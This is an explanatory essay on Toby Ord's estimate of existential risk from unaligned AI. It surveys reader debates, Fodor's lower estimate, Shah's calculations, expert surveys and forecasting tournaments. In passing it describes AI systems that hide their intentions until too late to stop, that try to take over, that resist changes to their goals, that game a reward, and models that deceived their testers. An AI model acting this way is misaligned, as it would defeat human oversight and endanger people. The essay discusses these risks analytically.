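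One reader gave a more concrete reason to expect trouble. The reader said that much of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* deals with ways an AI can end up doing something its programmer didn't intend. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt may learn to knock over flowerpots. If the AI is about as smart as a pigeon, its owner can switch it off and rewrite the goal, but the reader worried that this may not work with a much more capable one.

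Many of the doubts were about runaway self-improvement, which the commenters called FOOM. In this scenario, an AI as good as a human researcher designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the latest version is far beyond human control. A reader called Loriot thought this ignored what computer scientists know about hard problems. A general problem is at least as hard as the particular problems it includes, so nobody can make a hard problem easy by first building a machine that solves everything.

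Loriot's example was SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. According to Loriot, even the best ones struggle to work out whether you can put *n* + 1 pigeons into *n* holes without any sharing, although people praise these programs as if they could solve almost anything quickly.

10240 objected that, by the same logic, building a machine to lift a one-ton stone would be at least as hard as lifting the stone by hand, but people build cranes. Loriot answered that computation is different, because a mathematical proof that a problem is hard applies to every method, including asking an AI to find a better one. 10240 replied that humans can't solve those problems efficiently either, and this hasn't stopped them from cutting down forests and building cities.

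10240 has the stronger argument about the danger. An AI could overpower people by being better than they are at the things that bring power, without solving impossible problems. Loriot's argument works against stories in which an AI has practically unlimited computing power. But Loriot also thought AI would almost inevitably beat humans one day by every relevant measure, which is the situation Ord's 1 in 5 estimate is about. A slow change would give people more time to respond, but they could still hand over control gradually.

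Bugmaster argued that running Bugmaster's own brain 100 times faster still wouldn't enable it to translate a Chinese text. New science also needs experiments, which take time however quickly anyone thinks. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, took decades to build. Another reader answered that human brains are nowhere near the physical limits. They run on 20 watts, their signals travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and they have to fit through the pelvis at birth. This makes it likely that machines can go well beyond human intelligence, but it doesn't show how quickly they could do so.

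Some readers thought people would get a warning before a catastrophe. One expected that many AIs only slightly smarter than humans would overestimate themselves, try to take over and fail, which would give people practice before the harder cases. Another, 10240, hoped that an AI might propose bulldozing a city to build a mine before any AI was able to do it. Aotho replied that a truly intelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. Much of the case for a number above or below 1 in 5 depends on whether such a warning would come.

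A reader called Faza made an argument that would raise the estimate. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Faza concluded from this that nobody can verify that an AI will never do something terrible. Another reader correctly replied that Turing's result only rules out a method that works for all programs, and that people can prove things about particular ones. But the same reader thought existing tools were very far from being able to check an AI's morality.

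### Whether to use a number at all

Chris Smith, another reader, disliked both Ord's starting point and the sceptic's. He asked why people must be able to give a defensible probability for something they know almost nothing about.

Alexander replied that people have to act or not act, and that doing nothing amounts to treating the probability as low. Deciding whether to see a doctor about a cough involves a rough guess about how serious it is. Nobody has to put the guess into numbers, but numbers are more precise than words and can be multiplied, while "very likely", "pretty likely" and "somewhat likely" don't combine into a clear estimate. If Joe Biden has a 90 percent chance of winning the primary, Donald Trump then has a 70 percent chance of beating him, and Trump then has a 50 percent chance of cutting taxes, the chance of all three is about 32 percent.

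Smith accepted this for coughs, which people have had before. But he asked Alexander to imagine the first human to discover fire, and asked what the probability was that a second fire would burn down the whole world, cook things, release demons or lead to terrible weapons. Smith thought it more reasonable to say this person acted despite their ignorance than to say they acted on probabilities.

Alexander is right that nobody can avoid choosing, but a choice reveals less about a person's probability estimate than he suggests. Someone who won't pay $100 to prevent a $10,000 loss is acting as if the chance of the loss is below 1 in 100. The refusal doesn't show whether they think it is 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, or whether they have any number in mind.

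A reader called sclmlw tried to locate the disagreement by adding margins of error to Alexander's example. If each of the three probabilities could be off by 3 percentage points, the result is still useful. If each could be off by 30 points, sclmlw thought the answer could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The actual range is about 27 to 36 percent in the first case and 5 to 80 percent in the second, which is very wide but still excludes some values.

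Another reader defended using numbers by citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the best forecasters tend to think in probabilities and that training people to do so improves their forecasts. This is evidence for using numbers, but Tetlock mostly tested forecasts that he could check within a year or so, and nobody can yet check a forecast about the next hundred years.

Smith also warned against what the writer David Chapman calls a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a hard problem with one that looks easier but isn't. Ord's calculation is open to this criticism because the second of its two steps, estimating how likely AGI is to end in catastrophe, is nearly as hard as the original question. Splitting the risk does help with the first step, since people can study progress in AI and survey experts.

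### Ranges and single numbers

Aotho wanted Ord to give a range for each risk, and used an example with two coins to explain why. One is fair, and the other lands heads 40 percent of the time. Aotho argued that if you don't know which coin someone has picked, the most you can say is that the chance of heads is between 40 and 50 percent.

VoiceOfTheVoid thought you could say more. If the person picked a coin at random, the chance that the next toss lands heads is:

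0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

The range describes what you don't know about the coin, and the 45 percent figure includes that uncertainty. The figure changes as you watch more tosses. After 100 heads and 100 tails, there is a 1.7 percent chance that the coin is the biased one, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 49.8 percent.

Aotho answered with a bet. You pay $85,000 a round and get back $200,000 if the coin lands heads, for 100 rounds with the same coin. Using a 45 percent chance of heads, you expect to win $500,000. But you should expect to lose $500,000 if the coin is biased and to win $1.5 million if it is fair. Aotho thought the single number would mislead people into taking a dangerous bet, especially since the person offering it might well have picked the biased coin on purpose.

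VoiceOfTheVoid replied that the probability should include that suspicion. If you are 99 percent sure that the coin is biased, the chance of heads is 40.1 percent, and you should expect to lose about $480,000. A single probability can therefore account for a suspected cheat, but Aotho is right that it leaves out how the rounds are related. Because the same coin is used in all 100 rounds, they are likely to go well or badly together.

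An AI catastrophe this century either happens or doesn't, so it is more like one coin toss than a hundred, and it makes sense to give it a single probability. A reader asked what anyone would do differently if the risk from AI were somewhere between 0 and 20 percent instead of exactly 10 percent. The difference may not matter for a decision that has to be made today, with no chance to learn more.

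A range is still useful for showing how far an estimate might move. One commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* read Ord's remark that his figures could be three times too high or too low as a guess about how far new information could change his mind. Such a range matters when there is time to find out more. In Aotho's game, someone who could identify the coin before playing would refuse the biased one and play with the fair one. If each coin was equally likely, this would raise their expected winnings from $500,000 to $750,000, so identifying the coin would be worth up to $250,000.

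## Whether one in ten is too high or too low, and what depends on it

One reader on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long argued about AI risk, wondered why Ord's figure was so low compared with the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group known for its pessimism. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, once wrote that many of the people worried about superintelligent machines were 65 to 85 percent confident that such machines would drive humanity extinct. The reader asked whether everyone at Ord's institute in Oxford was more hopeful than that, or only Ord.

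The answers put Ord near the middle of the field. One cited a survey of people working on long-term AI risk, whose average estimate was closer to Ord's than to MIRI's. Elsewhere, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah guessed 1 in 20. He thought this would make him one of the pessimists at Ord's institute, with Ord more pessimistic still, but he wouldn't have been surprised by a median of about 50 percent at MIRI.

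Shah started from 1 in 10 for a world where nobody acts out of concern for the long-term future, and halved it because some people will. He later added about 4 percentage points for the chance that AI improves very suddenly, which took him to about 9 percent. But he said the numbers were made up and heavily anchored on his starting 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* warns that people could anchor on Ord's figures in the same way. If they do, later estimates close to Ord's are weaker evidence for his estimate than they seem.

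The LessWrong question also misstated the estimate as the chance that AI kills everyone. Ord's 1 in 10 includes catastrophes that people survive, so his figure for extinction alone must be lower, which widens the gap with MIRI's.

Another respondent objected to calling Ord optimistic, because nobody would take it as good news if astronomers announced a 10 percent chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2082. Someone replied that this was a good argument for spending much more on safety research, but not an argument against stronger measures, such as regulation that makes it impossible to develop AGI.

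### James Fodor's 1 in 2,000

James Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He complained that Ord never explains how he got his numbers, so nobody can check them. His own calculation has four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

The 0.5 is the chance that AGI arrives within a century. The other three numbers are the chances that it gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it then either wipes people out or stays in charge for good. Fodor asks readers not to take the numbers very seriously, but he defends the method.

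He has many doubts about the first step. AI researchers promised too much in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s, and they have no special knowledge of what it takes to write a novel or lead a country. In one survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave 2138 instead. Shah replied under the essay that he would still ask AI experts first, and that not knowing when AGI will come is no reason to think the risk is low.

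Fodor ends up using the same 50 percent chance of AGI as Ord, so they disagree only about what happens after it arrives. The probabilities of Fodor's three remaining steps multiply to 1 in 1,000, while Ord's figures imply 1 in 5.

Fodor argues that intelligence isn't enough to gain power. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but human power has grown enormously because people learned to cooperate on a larger scale and build on earlier generations' knowledge. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time. They took over existing institutions by inspiring loyalty and fear, which Fodor thinks would be hard for something without a body. Shah answered that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as everyone else was doing during the pandemic, and that if power depends on some ability other than intelligence, AI might become superhuman at that too. I think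 Shah is right about this step, since the AGI Ord describes outperforms people at almost every task, and that would include persuading and organizing them.

Fodor's third step is stronger. He says Ord assumes an AI that maximizes some reward and would therefore seek ever more resources and resist any change to its goals. People often settle for what is good enough, and an AI might too. He also expected scientists to be able to simulate a whole human brain before they could build AGI any other way, and a simulated brain could learn values much as a child does.

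Shah agreed that Ord's argument was weak here and offered another. If researchers keep giving AI fixed objectives, and AI becomes far better than humans at pursuing them, the result is almost certainly a catastrophe, so somebody has to find a different way to build it. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, was not persuaded. He compared this to opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole, which is true, but nobody is going to build a bomb like that. Shah said that if he didn't know how big the bomb had to be, he would count the black hole risk as a good reason to stop. Ngo did think AGI could be dangerous, but he thought nobody had yet published a satisfactory case for it, although the pieces existed in people's heads and private notes.

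In his last step, Fodor gives a 90 percent chance that an AI which had seized power would neither kill everyone nor keep that power forever. He reasons that such an AI would make its own choices, so its goals could change, just as human goals have moved beyond what evolution shaped people to want. Shah put the same chance below 1 percent. An AI hostile enough to subjugate people has no obvious reason to become kind. Changing only this step, so that the chance of extinction or permanent AI rule goes from 10 to 99 percent, raises Fodor's total to about 1 in 200.

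Shah then filled in all four steps himself:

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.012

That is about 1 percent. But he thought the steps described the wrong danger, because he expected many AI systems rather than a single dominant one. When he replaced the middle two steps with one, a 10 percent chance that many systems would want power and could take it together, his total was about 8 percent. His two answers, reached on the same day, differed by a factor of almost seven because he divided up the problem differently. Fodor's method is easier to check than Ord's, but a long chain of steps produces a small number unless each later step is likely once the earlier ones have happened.

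Fodor wanted to show that this century is not a precipice, so he also lowered the estimate for engineered pandemics, to 2 in a million. Even if he is right about both AI and pandemics, the remaining rows of Ord's table add up to about 1 in 18. Nearly all of that comes from unforeseen dangers and Ord's "other" group, which the essay does not address.

### Surveys and tournaments

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on methods described the 2024 results as coming soon. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5 percent, and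 the mean was 16.2 percent because some people gave much higher numbers.

Ord's figure is therefore twice the median but below the mean. The comparison isn't exact, because this question has no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 percent of researchers put the chance of consequences as serious as extinction at 10 percent or more, which is at least as high as Ord's estimate. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the 37.8 percent figure assumes people build AI that outperforms humans at everything, so it should be compared with Ord's 1 in 5 estimate, which also assumes such AI is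 built.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower estimates from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Experts on the various risks and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) tried to change each other's minds. The median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

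| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Ord (his own estimate) | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |

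These groups answered different questions, so someone who expects AI to rule over people rather than kill them could give a low answer in the tournament and a high one in the survey.

The form of the question can matter even more. In a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. The median for those who gave odds of "1 in" some number was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People seem to say 5 percent when they mean "unlikely", so I'm less inclined to rely on the researchers' 5 percent.

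The institute's newer panel of AI experts had a different problem with wording. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, noticed that a report gave a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the report.

More recent polls give much higher numbers, but their respondents were probably worried to begin with. Before the Harvard event started, its audience gave a median in the 40 to 60 percent range on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. In February 2026, 59 attendees at another event gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of the people who had predicted the year's AI results gave more than a 10 percent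 chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, but forecasting test scores a year ahead is very different from forecasting the fate of humanity.

One reason to trust the researchers more is that fear of AI isn't what led them to answer a survey. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and the people who have thought more about the risk often did so because it already worried them.

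### What Ord and Alexander have said since

Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said that his figures were rounded and that none of them had "moved that far". He thought the risk from AI had fallen in some ways and risen in others. The leading systems of 2019 were agents trained to win games, with no information about human values. Language models aren't agents by nature, and their training data includes an enormous amount about what people value, so the difficulty is now getting them to act on those values. Governments had also begun to take the risk seriously. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other, which worried Ord very much.

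By November 2025 some of the good news had faded. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said companies were again using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, and that this was making language models more like agents. Some models had tried to deceive their testers. He called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now", though he still thought AI progress might stall or AI might be fairly easy to align.

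Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI capable of taking over the world, is 2038. His 80 percent range runs from about three years to more than a century. If he leaves 10 percent on each side of that range, the chance that such AI arrives this century is between 50 and 90 percent. Multiplying that by his old 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe would give a total risk between 10 and 18 percent. He may have changed the 1 in 5 too, so this is only a rough guide to what he now thinks.

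In a 2023 post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated the chance of AI doom at about 33 percent, slightly above the top of Ord's range.

### Why 1 in 100 might be enough

The AI researchers' median estimate is within Ord's range of 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. The tournament experts' 3 percent is just below that range, and the superforecasters' and Fodor's estimates are far below it.

In *The Precipice* Ord argues that even a larger disagreement might not matter much, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move someone from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. By Bayes's rule, the evidence would have to be 11 times more likely if the danger were real than if it weren't. To move Fodor to 1 in 10, it would have to be about 220 times more likely. Ord adds that a risk of 1 in 100 would still be a key global priority. Wiblin makes the same point in his summary by noting that a 1 percent chance of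 extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

Someone who can't decide between two estimates should usually end up nearer the higher one. Giving equal weight to Ord's 10 percent and Fodor's 0.05 percent produces about 5 percent, which is half of Ord's estimate and 100 times Fodor's. Commenters on the EA Forum copy of *The Precipice Revisited* had a similar argument after a reader called Vasco put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 170 billion. Another reader objected that giving almost any weight to more pessimistic models would make the number far larger. Vasco replied that a model deserves less weight if its predictions are implausible. That is fair, but Vasco could appeal to six centuries of data on deaths in wars. There is no such record for AGI, so it is harder to justify giving Ord's estimate almost no weight.

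### The quarrel over spending

Ord wants the world to spend between 0.1 and 1 percent of its annual income, or about $80 billion to $800 billion, on reducing existential risks of every kind. In the comments on Alexander's review, Bugmaster misread this as a demand for at least 1 percent for AI alone. Alexander mentions that the world spends less on preventing existential risks than on ice cream, and a reader put the ice cream market at $57 billion.

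One reply to Bugmaster was that only a few dozen people were being paid to work on AI risk, so the world would be spending too little even if Ord's target were a thousand times too high. Bugmaster thought any money spent specifically on AI risk was wasted, but didn't mind people spending their own.

The cost of saving a life through AI safety work depends on the estimate. Suppose the world spent $40 billion a year on AI safety for a century, and this cut the risk by a tenth. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and ignore future generations. Saving a life would then cost $50,000 with Ord's 1 in 10, $500,000 with 1 in 100, and $10 million with Fodor's 1 in 2,000. US government agencies accept costs of around $10 million per life when they write safety rules, so even Fodor's figure might justify the spending by that standard. But the best malaria charities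 save a life for several thousand dollars, less than any of these three figures, so preferring AI safety to malaria nets on these assumptions requires counting future people.

The assumption that the money would cut the risk by a tenth matters as much as the estimate. A reader called JPNunez doubted that anyone could do useful work yet, comparing such work to preparing for aerial bombardment in 1500 by studying how to fight dragons.

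Others thought the money could do harm. One reader compared AI safety research to asteroid deflection, which Ord worries could be misused, and asked how anyone could be sure that a billion dollars for safety wouldn't help somebody build a dangerous AI by accident. Another said that for every person warning about all-powerful AI, a hundred equally clever people hear only that it is possible to build one.

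The reader who made the asteroid comparison proposed a simpler solution, stopping research on AI and on smaller transistors. Bugmaster called this neo-Luddism and said it couldn't work, because the sciences are so connected that progress elsewhere would soon make the forbidden step obvious. Another commenter expected North Korea to make its own chips and a black market to follow. But someone pointed out that North Korea would take a long time to match existing chips, and that few people would pay black-market prices for a chip 1 percent better. Another objection was that a moratorium makes little sense unless people can say what would end it.

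According to Wiblin, Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, and suggests that restrictions could extend to the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He admits that it could backfire, for instance if computing power piled up during the ban and everyone raced as soon as it ended. He thinks anyone who imposes an enormous risk on strangers should first have to show that what they are doing is safe, so his case doesn't rest on a high estimate of the risk. He also thinks building superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.
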